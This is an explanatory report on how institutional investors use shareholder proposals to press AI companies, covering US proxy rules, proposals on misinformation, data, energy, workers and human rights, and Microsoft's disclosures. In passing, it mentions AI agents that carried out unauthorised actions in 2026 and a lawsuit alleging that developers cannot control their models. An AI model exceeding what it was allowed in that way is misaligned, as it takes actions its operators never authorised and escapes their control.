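# Institutional investors and shareholder proposals on AI risk

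## What can shareholders make a company do?

Shareholder proposals on AI risk are written requests that investors put to a vote at the annual meetings of companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. They ask the board to address harms that artificial intelligence may cause, for instance by publishing a report or adopting a policy. Institutional investors cast most of the votes. These are pension funds, fund managers and state investment funds that hold shares for other people. They also write to companies, meet directors in private and vote on who sits on the board.

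What shareholders can demand depends largely on American corporate law, because most of the leading AI developers are American companies. According to *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, state law gives a corporation's board the power to manage it. The board leaves daily decisions to executives. Shareholders vote on directors, mergers, changes to the charter and executive pay. These votes don't cover which models a company trains or when it releases them.

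### Who owns the shares and who votes them

Institutional investors held roughly a third of the US stock market in 1970 and 55 per cent by 1985. The Congressional Research Service says this growth was perhaps the main reason shareholder proposals began to win majorities. An asset owner is the fund whose money is invested, such as a teachers' pension scheme or a sovereign wealth fund, which invests a state's savings. An asset manager, such as BlackRock or Vanguard, invests money for asset owners and ordinary savers, and often casts their votes too. Much of that money is in index funds, which buy every company in a market index and hold each one for as long as it stays in the index. Someone with retirement savings in an index fund may well have a small stake in Microsoft, but the fund's manager casts the votes that come with it.

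Mutual fund managers, who run pooled funds for the public, seldom file proposals but influence the outcome by voting. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, required mutual funds to publish their votes and required investment advisers to vote in their clients' best interests. Managers with hundreds of proposals to vote on often found it uneconomic to study each one, so they wrote their own voting rules or followed a proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how to vote. The two main proxy advisers are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. This system favours familiar proposals, such as electing the whole board every year, because managers have long had rules for them. Those rules may not cover a proposal about a new danger from AI.

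The people who write proposals form a much smaller group. Individuals dominated until the mid-1980s, when public pension funds took up the practice, and union pension funds overtook them by 1994. Ising, Mueller and colleagues, in *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World*, count more than 802 proposals in the 2025 season and attribute a substantial majority of them to ten filers. (They are lawyers at Gibson Dunn, writing from the companies' side.)

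Individuals who hold shares directly have tended to vote at low rates. Some of their votes may soon go to management by default. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026) describes programmes that let small shareholders commit in advance to voting as management recommends. SEC staff have accepted these programmes with conditions.

Several technology companies have dual-class shares, meaning that some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than the rest. A founder can own a modest part of such a company and still decide every shareholder vote.

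### One proposal, from filing to vote

Rule 14a-8, a federal regulation, lets small investors put proposals to a shareholder vote. It requires a company to print a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before the annual meeting that lists what they will vote on. The rule remains in force, but the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) sets out a plan to abolish it.

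Imagine a pension fund that wants a software company to report each year on how it tests AI models before release. The company sent out its last proxy statement on 20 April 2026. The fund's proposal must arrive at least 120 days before the anniversary of that date, so by 21 December. Under the text of the rule, the SEC's *Shareholder proposals*, the fund must have held voting shares without a break, worth at least

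- $2,000 for three years, or
- $15,000 for two years, or
- $25,000 for one year.

Before the SEC tightened the ownership requirements in 2020, an investor could submit a proposal after holding $2,000 of stock for one year, according to an SEC guide to the change. Investors may file together, but they may not pool their holdings to reach a threshold. Each may submit one proposal per meeting, of no more than 500 words including the supporting argument, and must offer to meet the company between 10 and 30 days after filing. A large pension fund can easily meet these requirements, and so can an individual who keeps a small holding for long enough.

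If the company wants to leave the proposal out, it bears the burden of proof. It has 14 days to point out a defect in the paperwork. To exclude the proposal on substance, it must rely on one of 13 grounds and file its reasons with the SEC at least 80 days before it files the new proxy statement. That deadline is 30 January 2027 if the company keeps to the same filing date.

The main threat to a proposal on AI is the "ordinary business" exclusion, which lets a company omit a proposal that deals with its ordinary business operations. Read broadly, that phrase covers nearly everything a company does. Dow Chemical relied on the exclusion, among other grounds, to keep a proposal against making napalm off its ballot. In 1970 a federal appeals court doubted that the exclusion applied, but the Supreme Court later vacated the decision as moot. Under SEC guidance from 1976, which has roughly held since,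 a proposal with significant policy implications generally escapes the exclusion. How SEC staff apply that standard has depended on who is president. The Congressional Research Service notes that they let through a broader range of environmental and social proposals under Biden than under Trump.

The software company would argue that testing products is part of management's daily work. The fund would answer that an unsafe model endangers the public and is therefore a policy question. The fund would also have to keep its request fairly general, because if the proposal dictated methods in detail, the company could object that shareholders were micromanaging.

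Under the "economic relevance" ground, a company may omit a proposal about operations that account for less than 5 per cent of each of its total assets, net earnings and gross sales, provided that they are not otherwise significantly related to its business. This helps a supermarket that uses one chatbot more than a company whose future depends on AI. The latter might do better to claim that it has already "substantially implemented" the request, by pointing to an existing report on responsible AI.

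Until recently, SEC staff informally judged whether a company could omit a shareholder proposal. The company asked for a no-action letter, in which staff say that they will not recommend enforcement if the company omits the proposal, and both sides usually accepted the answer as final. In November 2025 the staff stopped weighing the merits of nearly all such requests. Instead, they offered to state that they had no objection if the company represented that it had a reasonable basis for omitting the proposal. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) likens this to a rubber stamp. In August 2026 the SEC ended these letters, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026).

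Lawyers and investors disagree about how much damage the change did. In their *Petition Regarding Amendments to Rule 14a-8* (2026), pension trustees and other investors told the SEC that it especially hurt proposals on emerging issues such as AI, because no earlier staff guidance covered them, and that companies judged small filers unlikely to sue. A&O Shearman found no sign that companies had grown reckless. Filers submitted 627 proposals in the 2026 season and 398 reached a vote, a slightly higher share than the year before. Both accounts can be true, since the totals cover every subject and leave out proposals that investors didn't file because they expected to lose. A&O Shearman itself suspects that some filers moved to safer governance topics.

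Many proposals never reach a vote because the filer withdraws them in exchange for a promise from the company, such as a new disclosure. In 2021, a record year, filers withdrew 49 per cent of environmental and social proposals. The terms often stay private and nobody keeps a central register, so voting records leave out an unknown part of what proposals achieve. The SEC now treats frequent withdrawals as an argument against the shareholder proposal rule because it believes filers use the rule as leverage in negotiation.

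If the talks fail, the company prints the proposal, usually with a statement from the board urging shareholders to vote against it. The company must give the fund a copy of that statement at least 30 days before filing the proxy statement, in this case by 21 March, so that the fund can object to anything false or misleading. The proxy advisers publish their recommendations, and most institutions vote before the meeting opens. Someone must still present the proposal at the meeting. If nobody does and there is no good cause, the company may exclude that filer's proposals for the next two calendar years.

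A poor result can keep the subject off the ballot for years. If a similar proposal went to a vote within the last three calendar years, the company may refuse a new one when the latest result fell below a set level, looking back over five years to count the attempts:

| Times the subject has gone to a vote | Support needed to file again |
|---|---|
| Once | 5 per cent |
| Twice | 15 per cent |
| Three times or more | 25 per cent |

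Suppose the fund's proposal wins 12 per cent of the vote in 2027. That meets the first threshold, and the fund files again. In 2028 it wins 12 per cent again, which falls short of the second threshold, so the company may exclude the subject in 2029, 2030 and 2031. A different filer would not help, because the threshold applies to the subject matter. The percentages also include founders' votes. If insiders hold half the votes and oppose the proposal, 12 per cent overall means that 24 per cent of the outside vote supported it, and the company can still exclude it.

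### Why a defeated proposal can still move a board

The board may decline to act on a proposal even if it wins 55 per cent of the vote. State law leaves management to directors, so the SEC concluded long ago that a proposal ordering the board to do something would generally be improper. Filers therefore phrase their proposals as requests. By some estimates, these advisory (or "precatory") proposals make up about 98 per cent of the total.

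Shareholders can propose binding changes to a company's bylaws, but that route is narrow too. In *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a bylaw on reimbursing the costs of certain election contests was a proper subject for shareholders, but that it would violate state law because it could force directors to spend money in breach of their duty to the company. A bylaw forbidding a company to train a certain kind of model would presumably face the same objection.

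Boards often ignored majority votes. A study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that, among proposals that won majorities between 1997 and 2004, the share that companies implemented nearly doubled after 2002, to just over 40 per cent. Pressure from proxy advisers explains part of the rise. Since 2000, ISS has generally recommended withholding votes from directors who fail to implement a proposal with majority support. Such requests do not bind directors, but ignoring them can lose directors votes when they stand for re-election.

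Companies take notice of a shareholder proposal that wins 20 or 30 per cent of the vote, even though it fails. Glass Lewis expects a board to talk to shareholders and disclose what it has done once support passes 30 per cent. Lower support puts less pressure on the board, but a proposal that keeps getting more than 25 per cent can return every year, bringing more cost and publicity. A quarter of the vote is also more than the usual campaigners can gather alone, so it suggests that some large institutions voted against management, and directors will want those institutions' votes next spring. Where insiders hold half the votes and oppose a proposal, 25 per cent support overall means that half of the remaining votes were in favour.

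A company may change even after a shareholder proposal wins very little support. In 1970 campaigners put two proposals on social responsibility to General Motors' shareholders, and each won less than 3 per cent of the vote. Within months the company named its first African-American director and set up board committees on its environmental and social efforts. The votes may not have caused these changes, as the campaign had also drawn wide publicity.

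### The other tools, from strongest to weakest

Only a court can compel a company to act. In 1993 a federal judge ordered Wal-Mart to print a proposal on equal opportunity. Investors brought six such suits in the 2026 season, after the SEC staff reduced its role, compared with almost none in the previous fifty years. By A&O Shearman's count, three settled, one ended in the filer's favor and two ended essentially in the companies' favor. When AT&T omitted a proposal on workforce diversity data as ordinary business, New York pension funds sued, and the company soon agreed to print it. Such a suit can put a proposal on the ballot, but it does not decide the policy, and small filers cannot afford one.

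Shareholders can also vote against directors, which requires no filing and which no company can exclude. Whether they can defeat a director depends on the election rule. Under a plurality standard, an unopposed candidate wins with a single vote, whereas a majority standard lets shareholders defeat one. Nearly 90 per cent of S&P 500 companies had adopted majority voting by 2017, after investors had filed hundreds of proposals asking for it. However, a company cannot tell from a vote against a director whether the complaint is about AI, pay or something else, and the tactic fails wherever a founder holds most of the votes.

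The force of engagement, meaning private letters and meetings, depends on what the investor would do next if the company refused. A company will listen seriously to an asset manager that has 5 per cent of the votes and a record of opposing directors, but it may give a small charity only a polite hearing. Outsiders can rarely check what either investor obtained.

An open letter to fellow shareholders works only if it changes how they vote. An investor can argue for a proposal or against a director in a public filing called a notice of exempt solicitation, without sending out its own proxy cards. Ising and colleagues object that such campaigns don't have to disclose in detail who owns what or who is paying. The SEC has also proposed to end these notices, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements*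 (2026).

Selling the shares is usually the weakest way for shareholders to influence a company. The buyer gets the votes and may care less about the issue, and the seller gives up the right to file proposals. An index fund cannot sell its shares in a company over the company's conduct while the index includes it.

### Which developers these tools reach

As of December 2026, the public can buy shares in most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, which now makes the Grok models, went public in June, raising $85.7 billion according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Anthropic, the maker of Claude, followed on 19 November.

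Anthropic's public shareholders have very little power. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders together hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which elects four of the seven directors. An investor who first bought in the offering cannot meet the shortest holding period for filing a proposal under Rule 14a-8, one year, before November 2027. Index funds will own the company regardless. UA.News' *Виторг OpenAI майже на 20% відстав від внутрішнього прогнозу*, relaying the London newspaper City A.M., reports that it should enter the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December.

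OpenAI remains private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June but has postponed it to the first half of 2027, according to a Financial Times report relayed in UDN's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited safety as the reason (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*), but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story, describes weak sales and investors worried about the company's finances. The federal proxy rules cover companies that trade on an exchange or pass certain thresholds of size and shareholder numbers, so a private developer generally has no proxy statement in which a proposal could appear. Investors without a private stake in OpenAI can press it only through listed companies that own a stake, such as Microsoft.

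## What have shareholders asked AI companies to do?

In most proposals on AI, shareholders ask a company to publish a report, and in a few they ask the board to put a committee in charge of the subject. The proposals mainly concern harms that critics already blame on AI, such as false information, surveillance, heavy electricity use and pressure on workers. The published lists include no proposal to slow the development of more capable models.

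The number of AI proposals depends on what counts as one. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) puts the total at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in double digits for the first time, including requests about data centre emissions. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026), which excludes those requests, had found eight proposals at four companies by 21 May. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (2025) presents a list from the proxy adviser ISS that is broader still, including proposals that are not explicitly about AI if AI is central to the company's business.

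### From misinformation to data centres

Microsoft shareholders held one of the early votes on generative AI on 7 December 2023. Krist Novoselic, the bassist of Nirvana, presented a proposal on misinformation, which won 21 per cent of the vote, according to Fortune (2024). Arjuna Capital, a small sustainable-investment firm, led the filing. Open MIC's *Ahead of This Year's Elections, Shareholders Demand Transparency from Big Tech* lists its partners as Azzad Asset Management and two campaign groups, Ekō and Open MIC itself. Arjuna also led similar filings at Meta and Alphabet, which came to a vote in spring 2024.

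In February 2024 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, brought a proposal to Apple's annual meeting. The federation asked the company to disclose how it used AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted, according to MacRumors' *Major Shareholders Planning to Force Apple to Reveal Use of AI* (2024). Shareholders also filed AI proposals at media companies that year, including Netflix, Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. Glass Lewis thinks the 2023 Hollywood strikes were the likely reason, since actors and writers had fought the studios partly over AI.

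Media companies then stopped receiving these proposals. Glass Lewis found that all but one of the 2025 proposals on companies' use of AI, and all but two of those in 2026, went to technology companies or companies close to the sector, such as Tesla and Shopify. The exceptions were Berkshire Hathaway, Walmart and the Southern Company, an electricity utility whose shareholders asked for a report on the costs of data centres. Environmental requests about AI became more common in those two years, although environmental proposals overall declined.

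### What the proposals say

PRI, an international network of investors that promotes responsible investment, keeps a database with the wording of many proposals. The request in each begins with "Resolved" and is often much milder than the argument that follows.

PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation* gives the text of a proposal that Alphabet's shareholders voted on in 2026, which asked the board to "commission a third-party assessment" of further steps against false information. An earlier version at Meta, which PRI also records, asked the company to report yearly on risks to its "operations and finances, and to public welfare".

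Other filers want these companies to police speech less. A proposal at Microsoft in 2025 asked for a report on the risks of "GenAI bias against religion (including religious views) or political views", in the words of PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence*. PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI*, on a proposal at Alphabet, includes an argument that policies on misinformation and hate speech are censorship. It also includes an objection to shareholders' request the year before for a report on misinformation.

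The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group, asks about training data, the material from which a model learns. It is concerned about "unethical or improper usage of external data", such as personal information collected online or copyrighted work. The clause in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight* otherwise matches Arjuna's almost word for word, including the phrase about public welfare. NLPC isn't asking for less AI, and at Alphabet's 2025 meeting it argued that better privacy would help the company stand out from Microsoft and Meta (NLPC 2025). The same request has received more support at Microsoft than elsewhere, with 36 per cent according to PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*.

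A few proposals go beyond disclosure and ask the board to change how it supervises AI. SHARE (2026), a Canadian shareholder group, filed one at Alphabet with Parnassus Investments and PFA Pension. The filers say that Alphabet removed civil and human rights from the written duties of two board committees in October 2025. They responded with a proposal that would have given the audit committee "formal oversight on the responsible development and deployment" of AI, according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment*. A year earlier, Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders had voted on a request for a new committee of independent directors to deal with AI across its businesses and investments. The request won 3.56 per cent, according to PRI's *Charter committee to address risks of AI development and deployment*.

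Human rights proposals often concern a company's customers. Investors asked Alphabet to report on whether its products could assist "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting in contexts of governmental overreach". Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026) reported that they cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Microsoft investors filed a similar proposal asking whether customers, "such as military entities", misuse the company's AI and cloud services to commit abuses. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) also quotes a nun whose congregation filed a proposal at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces. She says it won 56 per cent of the votes of investors who weren't insiders. That would be an exceptional result,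 but the figure is the filer's own.

Shareholders have made requests to Meta about its advertising. Glass Lewis mentions proposals on the human rights impact of AI advertising, and in 2026 investors asked for an assessment of how Meta uses people's conversations with its chatbots to choose which advertisements to show them. PRI lists the 2026 request as *Board Oversight of Data Protection Assessment*.

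In 2026, shareholders asked Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to explain how they will meet their existing climate promises "given the massively growing energy demand from artificial intelligence and data centers" (quoted in Raimonde, 2026, *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*). The companies replied that they already published enough information. A climate-related proposal at Microsoft in 2025 asked about the AI tools the company sells for oil and gas production, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Microsoft Corp*.

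Some proposals concern AI's effects on workers. At Walmart, United for Respect asked for a report on how AI affects staff well-being. Ava Williams, a night-shift worker at a Spokane store, told Walmart's 2026 meeting that AI-driven targets were causing "injuries, burnout, and high turnover", according to ARY News' *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report* (2026). At Amazon, a filer asked for an AI advisory council focused on workers.

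The newest request concerns the financial return on AI spending. In November 2026 SOC Investment Group, which also campaigns on labour rights, filed proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle for their 2027 meetings. At Amazon, SOC Investment Group (2026) asks for the company's return on its investments in data centres, its own models and outside AI labs. It also asks how much future revenue Amazon would need to raise those returns to its average over the past ten years. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on AI, and its free cash flow over the latest twelve months was minus $42 billion.

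### Who files

Most of the groups behind these proposals were already campaigning for their causes before they turned to AI. As You Sow had spent years on climate, and it filed the data-centre requests together with Trillium Asset Management, Mercy Investments and the Presbyterian Church (USA), according to its *Investor Concerns Mount As Big Tech's AI Power Race Threatens Credibility* (2026). Religious orders care about war and the treatment of migrants, unions about jobs, and conservative groups about privacy and free speech. None of the groups exists mainly to prevent an AI catastrophe.

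The shareholders who file these proposals own very little of the companies. The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary and 55 other shareholders filed the Microsoft proposal on military customers, and together they hold a little over $300 million in shares. That is about 0.01% of the company, which Boardroom Alpha valued at $3.9 trillion in December 2025. Arjuna managed $319 million in total when it filed at Alphabet and Meta, according to Open MIC's *'Existential Risks'*.

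### Results at Apple, Amazon and Walmart

None of these three companies has lost a vote on AI. *Apple Shareholders Stunted* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) reports the Apple result for 2024, and GeekWire reported that all eight shareholder proposals at Amazon failed in 2025.

| Company and year | Request | Support | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2024 | Report on use of AI and ethical guidelines | Over 36 per cent | Grogan-Fenn |
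| Apple, 2025 | Report on how it obtains and uses AI data | 10 to 12 per cent | Boardroom Alpha |
| Amazon, 2025 | Report on data centres and climate targets | 20.1 per cent | Glass Lewis |
| Amazon, 2025 | Stronger board oversight of AI's human rights risks | Rejected | GeekWire |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on data centres and climate targets | 18.4 per cent | Glass Lewis |
| Amazon, 2026 | AI advisory council focused on workers | 0.001 per cent | Glass Lewis |
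| Walmart, 2026 | Report on AI and workers' well-being | Rejected | ARY News |

The AFL-CIO's proposal at Apple had unusual support. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and the British manager Legal & General, Apple's eighth and tenth largest shareholders, planned to vote for it. According to the filers at Berkshire Hathaway, ISS and Glass Lewis also backed it because they thought a report would help shareholders judge the risks without burdening the company much. A proposal at Apple a year later, in 2025, received less support, but the two votes aren't directly comparable because the later proposal asked about data.

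Amazon's two votes on data centres are comparable, and support fell slightly between them. The figure for the workers' council is low enough to treat with caution. In Boardroom Alpha's table of the least popular ideological proposals at large companies that season, the lowest result was 0.4 per cent, 400 times the Amazon figure. Perhaps the Amazon proposal reached the meeting in a way that kept it off most voters' forms. If so, we can infer little from the result about what institutions think of such a council.

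The ballot also leaves out proposals that were withdrawn or excluded before the meeting. Apple had no AI proposal to vote on in 2026, for the first time since 2023. The British campaign group Tulipshare had asked for a report on how AI and data centres might affect Apple's energy strategy, but withdrew the proposal after Apple moved to exclude it. Amazon gave notice that it would exclude seven proposals on various subjects that year, and none went to a vote. In 2025 it had tried to exclude twelve, but four still reached the ballot.

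### Has anyone asked about catastrophic risk?

Searches found no shareholder proposal on loss of control, existential risk or superintelligence. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it. Mishra's list of proposal subjects for 2022 to mid-2025 ranges from child safety to weapons development, but it doesn't include loss of control, a pause in development, or capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards.

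Later ballots are much the same. The eight proposals from 2026 that Boardroom Alpha lists cover data, misinformation, bias, water use, chatbots, workers and board oversight. Microsoft's ballot for 8 December 2026 has four shareholder proposals. AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* lists their subjects as climate disclosure, human rights checks, data operations in conflict zones and the separation of chair and chief executive. These lists mostly leave out proposals that companies excluded or filers withdrew, so shareholders may have made an unpublicised request for a pause or for thresholds.

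Some filers use the language of catastrophe when raising other concerns, such as misinformation and bias. An Open MIC article with "Existential Risks" in its headline describes Arjuna's requests about misinformation. The 2026 misinformation proposal at Alphabet warns of an "existential threat" to generative AI technology itself. It also quotes a US senator who had accused a Google model of inventing criminal allegations about her: "Shut it down until you can control it." The proposal itself asks for an assessment. The Berkshire Hathaway filers cited Warren Buffett's warning that AI development is irreversible, but their own examples were a biased hiring tool and false claims by Amazon's Alexa about an election.

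The Alphabet proposal on board oversight would probably have come closest to addressing frontier risk in practice. It asked for the audit committee to review how Alphabet carries out its policies on developing and deploying AI, presumably including the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's policy on dangerous capabilities. But the proposal tied this review to human rights risks, and it received only 3.7 per cent of the vote.

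SOC Investment Group's web page *Artificial Intelligence* says that the leading labs themselves acknowledge "significant, and perhaps existential, risks to society", but the group's four proposals for 2027 ask about profit. The Amazon proposal questions the company's move into frontier models, arguing that competitors have a long head start. A disappointing report could equally lead investors to demand that Amazon build less or that it sell more AI sooner to earn the money back.

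### Why filers ask for reports and not limits

A proposal forbidding Alphabet to train models above a certain size would be open to exclusion as ordinary business and micromanagement, whereas a request for a report leaves the decision with directors. Filers usually add that the company should prepare the report at reasonable cost and omit proprietary information, which answers objections about expense and confidentiality in advance. Companies can still object to such requests, as Apple did when it accused Tulipshare of micromanagement over a report.

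The large institutions that decide these votes also prefer requests that don't constrain the board. Glass Lewis concludes that investors are reluctant to override directors unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. At Alphabet in 2026, the request for a misinformation assessment won 9.3 per cent, well above the support for the proposed change to the audit committee's duties. The two proposals covered different subjects, so this is weak evidence that the form of the request affected the vote. PRI records that EdenTree Investment Management backed an earlier oversight proposal at Alphabet on the grounds that the audit committee was already doing the work and the proposal would put it in writing.

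Boards can portray even mild requests as unnecessary. *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that Shopify's directors called a proposal on responsible AI a "solution in search of a problem" and that shareholders rejected it. Bolder requests also risk a very low vote. At IBM, a proposal for a report on bias in the company's models won 2.4 per cent, below even the lowest threshold for filing again. If a group asked for a pause and won 2 per cent, it could therefore block another group's more modest proposal on the same subject.

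Filers sometimes request less than they want. Kelly Poole of As You Sow said that technology companies must commit to no new fossil fuels for their data centres, but her group's proposals ask only for a report. Such a commitment would not itself restrict AI models. Trillium, As You Sow's partner, said shareholders wanted a strategy that preserved both climate goals and "leadership in the AI economy".

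Nobody seems to have asked for a report on catastrophic risk, and none of this explains why. Shareholders could ask Alphabet to describe how it would detect and contain a model outside its control, using the same form as the requests about misinformation. The more likely explanation is who the filers are and what evidence they can offer. Climate groups and religious orders know their own subjects, and their proposals rest on harm that has already reached a court or a regulator. The Alphabet misinformation proposal, for example, cites lawsuits in Delaware, Washington DC, Minnesota and Brazil, but filers have no lawsuits to cite over a disaster that hasn't happened.

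That obstacle has shrunk since several AI agents carried out unauthorised actions in 2026, but filing deadlines make it hard for investors to respond quickly with proposals. Proposals for the spring 2026 meetings were due by about the end of 2025. Alphabet dated its last proxy statement 24 April 2026, so investors have until about Christmas to submit new proposals for its 2027 meeting.

Some critics doubt that more reports would help. The Deccan Herald opinion article *Alphabet's AI critics are asking the wrong questions* says that proposals look like "performative activism" when they let Alphabet commission its own disclosures instead of turning to regulators or independent researchers. The request for a third-party assessment of misinformation partly addresses this criticism, though Alphabet's board would still choose the assessor.

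People who want to stop AI development have turned to the courts rather than shareholder proposals. In November 2026 the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen and two other non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. The groups want to block the companies from developing their models, which they allege the companies cannot reliably control, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

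## What have shareholder proposals changed at Microsoft?

Shareholder proposals have led Microsoft to explain more about how it handles the risks of its technology, but there is little sign that they have changed what it builds or whom it sells to. Microsoft made its biggest concession in September 2025, when it cut off some services to the Israeli military, but journalists influenced that decision more than investors did.

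Microsoft is the clearest test of what proposals can achieve at a large AI company because no founder controls the vote. A proposal passes if it wins a majority of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. In 2021, shareholders passed an Arjuna Capital proposal about sexual harassment, which led to a report on the company's policies, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*. No proposal on AI has come close to a majority.

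### The votes from 2023 to 2025

The table shows the percentage of votes in favour of each request. The results come from Microsoft's *Form 8-K* for the 2023 meeting, its *Form 8-K* (2024) and Microsoft (2025). The board's arguments come from Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025).

| Report requested | Lead filer at the latest vote | Board's argument in 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
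| AI and misinformation | Arjuna Capital | Not on the ballot | 21.2 | 18.7 | – |
| Use of outside data to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center | New laws already require much of this | – | 36.2 | 13.4 |
| Data centres in countries with human rights problems | An individual shareholder | Microsoft already reviews these risks and reports on them | 33.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 |
| Customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary | Microsoft already does this work and outsiders check it | – | – | 26.3 |
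| AI tools for oil and gas production | As You Sow | The report would single out a narrow group of customers | – | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Bias in generative AI against religious or political views | American Conservative Values ETF | Existing safeguards and reports are enough | – | – | 0.7 |
| Censorship risk in a security programme for European governments | National Center for Public Policy Research | The report would duplicate others, and the filer misdescribes the programme | – | – | 0.8 |

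A proposal about weapons development, whose title doesn't mention AI, also won about 15 per cent in both 2023 and 2024.

Shareholders who supported these requests mostly didn't vote against the directors who opposed them. Every director won more than 91 per cent of the vote in all three years. In 2025, about 1.34 billion shares backed the request on customer misuse, while 438 million opposed the least popular director, so at least two thirds of the shares behind the request weren't voted against him. Directors have little reason to fear losing their seats if the board ignores such a request.

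### What the company disclosed

The best evidence that a proposal changed something concerns the data centres, where Microsoft gave shareholders a fuller explanation but kept its plans. The board opposed that request in 2025 but told shareholders that "each year it has been re-filed we have significantly enhanced our explanations". It described how Microsoft limits the risks in some countries, for instance by not offering facial recognition or by storing data elsewhere. The filer had complained that there was no evidence of a human rights assessment for a new data centre in Saudi Arabia. The board answered that an outside expert had helped carry one out, but it didn't list the risks the assessment had found. The board also concluded that Microsoft could operate the site responsibly.

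The link between shareholder proposals and changes at Microsoft is weaker for misinformation. Arjuna and its partners wanted a yearly report on the risks that AI-generated falsehoods posed to Microsoft's business and on how well its countermeasures worked, according to Open MIC's *Shareholders Demand Transparency from Microsoft on Material Risks of AI-Powered Disinformation*. After the 2023 vote, Microsoft published its first Responsible AI report, which covered some of the same topics. The order of events alone can't show that the vote led Microsoft to publish it. Open MIC, one of the filers, acknowledged that Microsoft didn't present the report as a response to the proposal and complained that it lacked measurable data. The group filed again, and support fell slightly. By 2025 the board was citing the latest edition of the report as a reason to reject the proposal on religious and political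 bias.

Support for the training-data request fell from 36 per cent in 2024 to 13 per cent in 2025, although the 2024 wording recorded by PRI matches the 2025 wording. A general loss of interest in shareholder proposals can't explain most of the fall, because support for the data-centre request dropped by less than five percentage points over the same period. Microsoft's lobbying of its shareholders may have contributed. In the financial year that ended in June 2025, the company approached investors holding more than 35 per cent of its shares to discuss training data and the relevant laws. It also spoke to the filer.

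The law had also changed. The board pointed out that the European Union's AI Act required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data from August 2025, and that California would require something similar from January 2026. Investors who wanted this information could reasonably expect to get it without a shareholder report. If so, lawmakers achieved more here than the filer, although the high vote in 2024 may have prompted Microsoft to talk to its investors.

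Support fell below the 15 per cent that a subject needs to return after two votes, so Microsoft can refuse further proposals on training data until 2029. The same applies to proposals on AI tools for oil and gas, on which the board offered no new disclosure.

### The Israeli military's use of Azure

Reports about the war in Gaza prompted the proposal on customer misuse. By early 2025, news organisations had alleged that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's AI and its cloud platform, Azure, in attacks on Palestinians. Employees had been raising concerns since 2024, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, a group that works with the filers.

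Microsoft reviewed the allegations itself and then brought in an outside firm. In May 2025 it announced it had "found no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

The shareholders filed their proposal on 1 July 2025. According to their briefing *Risky Business* (2025), 59 shareholders took part, with more than $80 million in shares. They asked the board to report on how well the company's human rights due diligence worked, meaning the checks it uses to find and try to prevent harm connected to its business. The filers argued that the May statement said too little about how Microsoft had investigated or what it meant by "harm". They also cited Chinese start-ups that had passed through a Microsoft support programme and later worked with police in Xinjiang, where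 the government represses the Uyghur minority. Microsoft replied that those companies were no longer its customers.

In August the Guardian made the allegations more precise, reporting that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft ordered a second review from the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm, and promised to publish the factual findings. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reports that current and former employees and local activists set up a protest camp at Microsoft's headquarters that month. Investor Advocates for Social Justice says that Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in protests.

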